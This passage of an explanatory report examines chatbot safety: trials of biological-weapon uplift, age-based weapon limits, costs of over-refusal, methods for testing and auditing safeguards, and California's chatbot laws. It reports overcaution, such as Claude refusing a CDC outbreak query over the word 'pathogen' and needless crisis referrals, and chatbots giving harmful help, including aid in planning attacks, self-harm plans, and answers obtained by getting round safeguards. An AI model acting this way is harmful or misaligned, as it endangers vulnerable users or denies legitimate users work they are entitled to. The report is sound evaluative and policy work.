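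By 2025 the results had changed. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Each group had only about ten people, but the size of the gap helped persuade Anthropic that it couldn't rule out a serious risk.

Two larger trials from early 2026 seem to contradict each other. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting the information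 they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

In the other trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory attempting harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 who had only the internet. The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

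Both results can be right, because one trial tested whether novices could find correct answers and the other tested whether they could make an experiment work. The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on the whole project, since only about nine people completed the core tasks. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much stronger. But the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

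The difference between the two estimates is large enough to change what a chatbot should do. In the earlier comparison of expected harm, one attacker threatened 10,000 lives and refusing everybody's question led to five deaths. If the attacker has a 0.1% chance of success without a chatbot, a chatbot that makes success 1.4 times as likely adds four expected deaths, slightly fewer than refusing would. One that makes success 4.2 times as likely adds 32. The second calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because making answers more accurate doesn't raise an attack's chance of success by the same factor. But a provider that has seen only these trials can't be confident that the smaller number is right, and wrongly relying on it would be a worse mistake than wrongly relying on the larger one.

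### Accurate text and practical ability

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and often can't put into words. A beginner may follow a correct written protocol and still fail by handling the material too roughly or not recognising that a culture has died. Even if the experiment succeeds, an attacker would still have to produce enough material, keep it active and spread it to use it as a weapon.

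The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard it can be to make such weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Danzig et al., 2011) describes a group with trained scientists, plenty of money and several years to work. The cult's biological attacks killed nobody, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, so the need for tacit knowledge protects against some weapons more than others. For a simple poison, that protection may be very weak.

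A demonstration by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a similar limitation. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* recounts how he asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a deadly pathogen. It gave him instructions and told him which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. This showed that the instructions were accurate and the materials were available. But Esvelt is an expert who could tell a good answer from a bad one, and he never had to assemble the pieces into a working pathogen. He now wants companies to withhold a wider range of biological information.

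Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They think much of it can be put into words and that current models can guide a motivated person through the difficult steps. Astra's results on hands-on questions fit this view. SecureBio also found that a version of Astra without refusals could rebuild biological AI models from published papers and reach 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For work on a computer, a novice may no longer need the skill, because the model can do the task. Laboratory work still has to be done by hand, and the only large trial of such work found no clear benefit, so the tacit-knowledge argument remains reasonable for biology unless newer models overturn that result.

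### Where age matters

A provider should withhold detailed help with pathogens from users of every age. If anything, a 50-year-old is more likely than a 15-year-old to have the money and equipment to use it. Children should be able to learn as much ordinary biology as adults, so a 13-year-old who asks how vaccines work or why influenza returns every winter should get a full answer.

A user's age matters for firearms, drugs and explosives, because society already treats minors differently from adults in these areas. American gun dealers may not sell any firearm to a 15-year-old, and parents lock cabinets largely to keep children out. An adult who asks how to choose a hunting rifle may be planning a lawful purchase, but a 15-year-old can't make that purchase, so he loses less if a chatbot refuses to advise him on it. Teenagers are also more likely than adults to act on impulse and less likely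 to foresee the consequences.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind on 30 October 2026. Constantin reported that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looked harmless. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) confirms that the rule covers everyone OpenAI classifies as a teenager, so it also affects adults whom the age prediction model mistakes for teenagers. OpenAI expected the changes to begin within weeks.

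A second set of limits applies to everybody. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even if it is available online, and it won't reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs. Some attackers have studied earlier attackers closely, which is a reason to apply the limits to adults too, although doing so makes ChatGPT less useful to historians and criminologists.

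When an adult's recent chats show signs of possible violence, ChatGPT applies stricter limits to information that somebody could misuse, such as information about weapons. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI as saying that it was "working to apply those stricter limits" to anyone it believes is under 18, whatever their chats contain.

The rule doesn't accuse teenagers of anything or alert anyone, even if it sounds unfair when nearly all of them will never hurt anyone. And a teenager who is planning an attack may well ask only questions that look harmless. Constantin also reports that since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes their child's account over violence. That step is separate and more serious, and a question about hunting shouldn't trigger it.

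Whether the rule is reasonable depends on what OpenAI means by "practical information". *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) also points out that the rule covers questions that appear harmless. A 16-year-old who hunts with her mother needs to know how to carry a rifle safely. A boy who finds a gun at a friend's house needs to know to leave it alone and fetch an adult. Refusing to answer these questions would make teenagers less safe. OpenAI could avoid this by having ChatGPT refuse only questions about obtaining, building or modifying weapons or getting past locks or alarms, and still answer questions about safety, law, history and physics.

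The same approach works for drugs and explosives. A chatbot should not help a 15-year-old buy drugs, but if her friend has taken something at a party and won't wake up, it should immediately tell her to call an ambulance and explain what to do until it arrives. Age makes less difference for explosives, because the chatbot should withhold the dangerous details from adults too. It can still teach a pupil why some reactions release energy faster than others.

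In OpenAI's tests of some of its age rules for under-18s, Astra's largest gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Those results came before the October announcement, so they can't show whether the new weapons rule prevents harm or how many innocent questions it blocks.

### The cost to students, scientists and health workers

OpenAI reports that 18 million people a week use ChatGPT's interactive maths and science features, so even a low rate of wrongful refusals could affect many students. A refusal can also lead a curious 14-year-old to think that an ordinary question about bacteria is suspicious.

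The errors can also affect public health work. Digi.no reports that earlier in 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, because the chatbot refused questions containing the word "pathogen". Refusing because of a single word is especially hard to defend, since attackers can avoid the word and the refusals then obstruct epidemiologists who use it in their ordinary work.

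Commercial pressure and concern for researchers can be hard to tell apart here. The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because that could block health researchers. The cruise ship case suggests this concern was real, but it doesn't justify giving step-by-step instructions for a poison, which few health researchers would need from a consumer chatbot.

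OpenAI's newest figures show the trade-off. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor overall, but more in biology.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe replies | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe replies | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: no unnecessary refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

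Astra gave 55 fewer unsafe replies than Sol per 1,000 severe requests, but refused 11 more of every 1,000 harmless ones. Harmless requests are far more common. If there were 10,000 of them for every severe one, Astra would refuse about 2,000 more harmless requests for each unsafe reply it prevented. Those refusals may be justified if the unsafe reply could contribute to an epidemic and the refused users can look in a textbook, but less so if the classifiers would have blocked the reply anyway. OpenAI measured the model without its classifiers and used difficult requests, so the true ratio could be quite different.

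A provider can reduce the harm to legitimate users without giving attackers more help. The chatbot can explain the general science, leave out the few details that would help someone make a weapon, and say that it left them out, rather than refuse the whole question. A student can then ask a teacher for the rest, and a scientist can apply for vetted access. OpenAI could also vet health agencies before the next outbreak, because an epidemiologist with infected passengers on board can't wait for approval.

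A vetted-access programme for organisations leaves out lone researchers, doctors in small practices and pupils with ambitious science projects. Laboratories in poorer countries that the provider has never heard of may also find it harder to join. People without vetted access can use only the ordinary chatbot, so its wrongful refusals in biology deserve as much attention as its dangerous answers.

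## Testing whether the safeguards work

In November 2026, a campaign group reported that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In its own tests of its recent models, OpenAI found that between about 1% and 14% of replies about self-harm were unsafe. Both results may be accurate, because the testers wrote different messages, used different kinds of account and counted different things as harm.

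### Choosing the users, messages and judges

Testers can't use suicidal children to test a chatbot, so they invent users, called personas. These need to vary in how much they reveal. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes VERA-MH, an open-source test with ten personas at four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate. Some tell the chatbot plainly how they feel, and others only hint. If all of them spoke plainly, a chatbot could score well and still miss a boy who mentions only that he has given away his guitar.

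Test results also depend on whether the prompt reveals the user's age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how language models answer the kinds of questions that children aged 7 to 11 ask. Some prompts gave no sign that a child was writing, some included hints, and some stated the child's age. Hints raised the models' scores by 8.6–46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9–30.4%. A tester who says the user is nine may therefore get much better replies than a real nine-year-old who just asks the question. The models' behavior also varied across languages and countries, so good results in English may not hold for a child who writes in another language.

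Some personas should be adults. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, includes people who want a chatbot's help to harm a child as well as children at risk. It found significant gaps in every leading model it tested.

Testers must then decide how long each conversation lasts. Single-message tests are easy to run and compare, but they can't detect a chatbot that starts well and gradually gives in. In simulated conversations, Arif and colleagues saw the quality of replies fall by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale. Among longer tests, VERA-MH stops at 20 turns or 4,000 words so that clinicians have a similar amount to read each time. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) also uses 20 turns, because most conversations in a pilot had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth. In those conversations, however, a language model played the user.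 A real teenager may come back the next night after a fight with her father, and a 20-turn test can't show how a chatbot responds after months of such conversations.

Testers also need to repeat each test, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If a dangerous reply appears once in every 50 attempts, a tester who sends the message once has a 2% chance of seeing it, while one who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once.

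Someone then has to judge the replies. Clinicians know what good care looks like, but they often disagree. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between a clinician and a language model acting as judge was slightly higher, at 0.49.

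This makes model judges look good, and they can read thousands of conversations that no clinician has time for. But a model can apply the same mistaken standard every time. If it always forgives a warm reply that ignores a warning sign, it will be very consistent and still wrong. The better comparison is with the average of several clinicians, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. If ρ is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, then

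reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the study, a single clinician's ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.31. Averaging the ratings of three clinicians would raise it to 0.57, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.80. A provider that has one psychologist check its model judge therefore doesn't learn much about whether the judge is right.

Finally, testers have to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. The companion study partly solves this by recording seven kinds of protective behaviour, including listening without judgement and encouraging human connection, so a bare refusal earns little credit. But a test also needs to check whether the chatbot answers harmless questions, such as a pupil asking what depression is.

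### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a provider runs 300 test conversations about suicide and finds no harmful replies. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 safe results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.01

If a chatbot has no failures in 300 test conversations, the provider can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 100 conversations. The provider can't conclude that the chatbot never fails, or even that it fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. A chatbot that fails once in 200 conversations on average would still pass this test 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n trials rules out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

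Even one in 10,000 may not be good enough for a product as popular as ChatGPT. Going by OpenAI's estimate, about 1.5 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose each receives ten replies a week on the subject, and one reply in 10,000 is harmful:

1.5 million × 10 × 1/10,000 = 1,500 harmful replies a week

That is about 78,000 a year. If the rate were one in 1,000 replies, it would be 15,000 a week, and a test with 300 clean replies couldn't reliably distinguish between the two rates.

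The risk is also greatest for people who send the most messages. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, somebody who receives ten replies has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful one, while somebody who receives 5,000 over several months has a 39% chance, even if the safeguards don't weaken as the conversation grows.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what users write. Sending the same message three hundred times can show how the chatbot handles that message, but very little about how it handles others.

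### Two tests from 2025

McBain's team at RAND, an American research organisation, repeated its tests unusually often. It asked three chatbots the same 30 questions 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies. The repeats let the researchers tell whether a chatbot always answered the same half of the intermediate-risk questions or answered each of them half the time. The second pattern is more worrying, because whether a user gets a risky answer then depends on luck. The study also counted refusals of harmless questions.

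Clinicians rated the risk of the questions, and the researchers then recorded whether each chatbot answered directly, which doesn't show whether the answer was careful or reckless. The questions were also single messages, so the study couldn't show what happens once a chatbot has a lot of information about the user.

For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created three 13-year-old personas, one for suicide and self-harm, one for eating disorders and one for drugs and alcohol. Researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and recorded conversations of up to two hours on ChatGPT accounts that gave the user's age as 13. They then sent each of the 60 prompts to the model 20 more times and labelled 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

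The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) explains, however, that the headline figure comes from 1,200 GPT-4o replies obtained through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use to reach a model directly, and not from the teenagers' accounts. The figure therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT would have given harmful replies to a 13-year-old with an account. The recorded conversations show that ChatGPT could give such replies, but three conversations are too few to calculate a rate. An Associated Press report on more than three hours of these chats, carried by PBS, found that ChatGPT typically warned the personas about the danger but then gave them detailed plans anyway.

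The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,200 replies. If all the replies were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. But the 20 replies to each prompt tend to resemble each other. If they always got the same label, the test would contain only as much information as 60 replies, and the margin would be about 13 points. The real margin is probably somewhere in between. Neither figure accounts for the fact that the researchers wrote the prompts to find failures.

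The group ran another test in 2026, *Safety Not Found*, which produced the 41% figure. (Newsroom America calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, apparently by mistake.) The share of harmful replies rose to 82% when researchers used simple ways around the safeguards. The first figure is closer to what a naive child might see, and the second to what a persistent one might. The group also says OpenAI failed to notify parents in almost every case where a child seemed to be in crisis. The fall from 53% to 41% may reflect some progress, but we can't tell how much unless the prompts, accounts and labels stayed the same.

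### Teenagers who plan violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN also tested how chatbots respond to users who might harm others. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested ten popular chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the tests produced more than 700 replies.

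ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity's chatbot helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently tried to discourage the user, doing so in 76% of its replies, and it often added details of a crisis line.

Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, though still alarming. The 700 replies came from ten chatbots, about 70 each, so the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is about two replies and means little. Claude's 76% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, or more if the replies within each scenario were similar. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between a chatbot that nearly always helped and one that usually refused.

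A bigger weakness is that the percentages don't measure uplift, which would take something closer to the trials with novices. They also don't measure whether Claude would have refused to help a pupil writing about the causes of political assassinations, so it may be turning down legitimate requests that the figures don't count.

Account settings also make the comparison harder. Claude is for adults only, so a 13-year-old boy could use it only by giving a false age. The results are a year old, and OpenAI has since tightened its rules on discussing weapons with teenagers. Only a repeat of the same test could show whether the change worked.

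### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

Common Sense Media was better able to measure change because it had tested teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. It sent the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts across the two periods.

The mental health testing was the most careful. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, so the chatbot's replies could not influence the standard. Testers then recorded what each reply contained. The next table shows Common Sense Media's results for those 201 prompts on the accounts of 13-year-olds.

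| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | nearly all | 13% |

The claim that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the 74% figure. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The share of replies with a hotline fell more overall, but the change varied widely by subject. It fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% for depression, while for drugs and alcohol it rose from 4% to 58%.

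The most worrying change is that ChatGPT asked fewer questions after the launch. It had often asked whether the user felt faint or was all right at that moment, but afterwards it mostly gave advice without asking. A teenager who has hurt herself needs someone to find out how badly she is hurt, and a kind, accurate reply can still fail to do that.

ChatGPT generally didn't help users attempt suicide, harm themselves or sustain an eating disorder, and the clinical reviewers thought much of its advice was sound. But it referred people too often in some areas. It gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none called for one. A teenager who sees a crisis number every time he asks about concentrating in class may stop reading it.

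Common Sense Media tested parental alerts separately. It opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and had four personas talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours required, but others had not.

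Suppose only six accounts had finished linking. With no alerts from six accounts, the earlier calculation gives

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.39

So even if OpenAI is right about the other accounts, the alerts probably reach parents within an hour in fewer than 40% of such cases. This figure is less certain because the personas shared scripts, but an alert that nearly always works would be unlikely to produce this result.

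Older test accounts did produce four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour of the relevant conversation. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive chats than on how serious any one chat is. That may be right, but these accounts had sent hundreds of prompts about a dozen or more conditions. A human reviewer who saw a supposed 13-year-old move from mania to purging to psychosis might well have suspected a test. A provider could settle the question by publishing how many flags its reviewers dismissed and why.

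OpenAI disputes the other findings too. It told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The testers' seven-day trial was too short to show that prediction never works, although two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use the adult version. OpenAI also said its much larger dataset showed more crisis hotlines appearing for users under 18 during the same period.

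The number of hotline referrals can rise while the share of replies that include one falls. Suppose teenagers had 150,000 conversations that needed a hotline in July, and ChatGPT provided a hotline in 100,000 of them. If they had 200,000 such conversations in September and ChatGPT provided a hotline in 120,000 of them, the number of referrals would rise by a fifth while the share fell from 67% to 60%. OpenAI could resolve the dispute by publishing the number of conversations that needed a hotline and how it identified them.

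Common Sense Media acknowledges that the study has limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the new settings may not have caused the differences. Testing adult accounts on the same dates would have helped, because a change in the model would probably have affected them too. Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors, and the Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, discloses that it gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates.

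Its earlier work suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit messages about suicide but still missed signs of other mental health conditions. Companies may have improved most on the messages that testers and journalists were most likely to try.

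### Why company results look better

The three results in the next table seem to describe very different chatbots. Part of the difference comes from what the testers counted.

| Test | What the testers used | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulated distressed user | A reply that broke OpenAI's policy | 14% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025 | GPT-4o through the API | A reply that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour | 53% |
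| Common Sense Media, 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens on a 13-year-old's account | No hotline, professional or medical resource where psychiatrists wanted one | 26% |

Tests of a chatbot's safeguards can judge the same reply differently because they measure different things. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that she has felt hopeless for weeks, and ChatGPT replies warmly and urges her to tell her mother. The reply would probably pass OpenAI's test because it follows the company's principles for teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate would have no reason to call it harmful. But if the psychiatrists had decided that her message called for a crisis resource, Common Sense Media would mark the reply as a miss, because a parent doesn't count as a hotline, a professional or a medical resource.

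Campaigners and companies also use different prompts. Campaigners often ask directly for something dangerous, whereas a company may test whether its model notices distress that the user barely mentions. A company also bases its prompts on problems it already knows about and may have trained the model on similar prompts, so its score can improve faster than the product does. Outsiders tend to write prompts that produce shocking results, because those attract more attention.

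Tests also differ in what they cover. OpenAI often tests a model without ChatGPT's classifiers, and outsiders who use the API also test without ChatGPT's protections. Testers who use the app test the whole system, including the age settings and alerts. Testing the model alone can't reveal that an alert never reached a parent, or that ChatGPT interrupted a conversation about psychosis to ask which of two replies the user preferred, as happened to Common Sense Media's testers.

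These differences don't make either side's numbers the correct ones. A provider could measure how much each difference contributes to the gap by running the outsiders' prompts on its own systems, first through the API and then on a teenager's account, and scoring the replies by both definitions. If the failure rate were 50% through the API and 20% on the teenager's account, the age settings would explain much of the gap, but if it were 50% on both, they would explain almost none of it.

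### What an audit should contain

In a credible audit, the auditor would choose the test conversations, keep some of them secret from the provider, and be able to publish the results without its approval. Secrecy matters because a company can easily train a model to pass questions it has already seen. Common Sense Media wants outside evaluators to have access before and after a product's release, and wants OpenAI to share its internal definitions and test results. Access before release gives the company time to fix a fault, and access afterwards shows whether the fix still works after the next update.

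The auditor should test the product on the kinds of accounts people use, including linked and unlinked accounts for several ages, and trace each warning from detection to delivery. For a suicidal 15-year-old, the auditor would check whether a classifier flagged the conversation, how long a reviewer took to read it, and whether her mother's phone received an alert. Common Sense Media could see only the last step, so it had to guess what triggered OpenAI's alerts.

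The published report should give the model version, the test dates, the number of different prompts and the number of repeats. It should separate short conversations from long ones and report needless refusals alongside harmful replies, with margins of error for both. If clinicians rated the replies, readers need to know how often the clinicians agreed. A single average would hide too much, because a chatbot can respond well to depression but badly to psychosis.

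Simulations can't replace real conversations, so the auditor should also read a sample of those, with names removed and strict rules about who sees them. The sample must include conversations that the classifier didn't flag, because the people it missed can only be found there. Most of these conversations are about things like recipes or homework, so reading them at random would waste nearly all of the reviewers' time. The auditor could read more of the ones that scored just below the threshold and some that scored much lower, then weight the results to estimate how many people the classifier missed in total.

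An audit covers a product at one point in time, so providers should also publish incident reports when a safeguard fails. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants companies to release regular figures on safety violations, compliance with age limits and how safeguards perform in real use. Totals help, but engineers at other companies learn more from the details of one failure. A useful incident report would explain in general terms what the chatbot did, which safeguards responded, when an employee first saw the conversation, how many other users the same fault affected and what the company changed. It should leave out the user's identity, any method of suicide or attack, and anything that would help someone bypass the safeguard.

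In an invented example, a chatbot helped a 15-year-old girl hide injuries from her parents in March. The classifier flagged 14 of her messages over nine days, but no reviewer read them because newer flags kept moving ahead of hers in the queue. The provider found that the same fault had affected 212 other accounts, offered those users help and changed the order of the queue on 2 April. It then reran 3,000 simulated conversations with repeated flags. The number that waited more than a day for a reviewer fell from 160 before the change to 11 after it.

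## Meeting the requirements of the law

In September 2026, California passed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It begins to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require independent audits of some chatbots from 2029. Until 2027, providers in California must follow an earlier statute, SB 243, most of which will stay in force afterwards.

### SB 243, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the effective date as July 2027, but only the reporting duty starts then.

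The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. The official text (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in a human-like way, can sustain a relationship over many conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how a company markets it, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect in *Adam's Law* that it will cover some general assistants. A chatbot that remembers a teenager's troubles between conversations and comforts her would probably qualify, even if she mostly uses it for homework.

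The first duty is disclosure. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, the provider must clearly state that it isn't. Advocates told Axios, in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), that this test invites disputes about who counts as reasonable. Providers must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The statute also bars a provider from letting its chatbot talk to anyone unless the provider maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the provider must publish its details on its website. The statute does not specify how many of these users the provider has to detect or what else the reply should contain.

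The wording could also encourage refusals. In its yearly report, a provider must describe its protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, that means a chatbot that stays silent on the subject, as Meta's did under its August 2025 rule. But this clause only requires a description, and the clause requiring the protocols themselves concerns harmful content. A provider can reasonably read the two together as prohibiting responses that encourage suicide or describe methods, while allowing the chatbot to ask a user whether she is safe.

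The provider has three further duties that apply only to users it knows are minors. It must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, providers must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, but need not include the number of conversations that needed one. The public therefore won't be able to tell whether a rise in referrals means better detection or more users in distress.

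Under SB 243, anyone injured because a provider broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law doesn't give any regulator the job of enforcing it. Someone harmed after a chatbot failed to refer them to a crisis line might have a good case, but a parent who notices that a company never published its protocol would find it much harder to show an injury.

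### What California added in 2026

Adam's Law, or SB 1119, is much more demanding. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires companion chatbot providers to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child safety audits. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

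A provider must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. On a phone, it will mostly rely on a signal from the operating system or app store that puts the user in one of four age brackets. On the web, it must meet a standard that California's attorney general is still writing. Eichen and Leong report that the draft allows facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not self-declaration. The draft is stricter than the rule for phones, where the signal may repeat an age that somebody typed when setting up the device.

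A provider that doesn't want to check ages can treat every user as a child. But it would then have to limit adults to two hours of chat a day until it had actual knowledge that they were adults, which few providers of general assistants could accept.

Adults-only services must determine users' ages and publish a description of how they do it, but they are exempt from the design rules and audits. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, Anthropic could not rely on web users' confirmation that they are at least 18.

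Under the statute, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. It can therefore comply without alerting a parent, although Lecher reports that providers will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. A provider that alerts a parent must tell the child, and it may not alert the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. This exception would protect the girl whose father has threatened to throw her out, provided a reviewer reads enough of the conversation to notice his threat.

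If a provider knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also preserve the relevant records for at least three years.

From July 2027, children's accounts will by default have persistent memory and push notifications turned off, and use will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If the Raines' figures are right, Adam was using ChatGPT for nearly twice the daily limit by March 2025. A teenager who wants more time will have to either ask a parent to link accounts or pretend to be an adult. If more parents link accounts, alerts might reach more families. The memory rule makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, so it should not prevent OpenAI from keeping its safety summaries.

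The time limits contain no explicit exception for a crisis. A girl who has used up her two hours on homework may then write that she wants to die. The provider can still connect her to a crisis line, but it needs to decide in advance what else the chatbot may do once her time has run out.

The law also requires providers to take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include encouraging a child to self-harm or hurt others, discouraging her from telling an appropriate adult about a danger, simulating romance, and flattering her excessively. The chatbot that told the invented 14-year-old it made sense to keep her troubles from her mother would probably have broken the rule about telling an adult. The rule against encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support is harder to interpret. A provider could respond by making its chatbot cold, although a warm reply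 that helps a teenager talk to her aunt discourages reliance.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, a provider must assess the risks to them and take steps to reduce those risks. Audits are first due by January 2029 and then every two years, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption will cover many small companion apps, which may be more dangerous than a large company's assistant. Auditors must examine a provider's policies, controls and evidence that they work. They don't have to test the chatbot themselves or publish a failure rate, and the public will see only a high-level summary.

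Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California enacted AB 1405, so the shorter version should apply. That version omits the longer one's rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 covers them.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Suppose that a fault like the one in the invented incident report affects 213 children, and that a court treats it as one negligent violation:

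213 × $5,000 = $1.065 million

If a wrong default setting affected 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million.

Children and their parents can also sue, but only for actual harm and only over the crisis protocol, default settings and other safeguards for child users. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law has no $1,000 minimum award.

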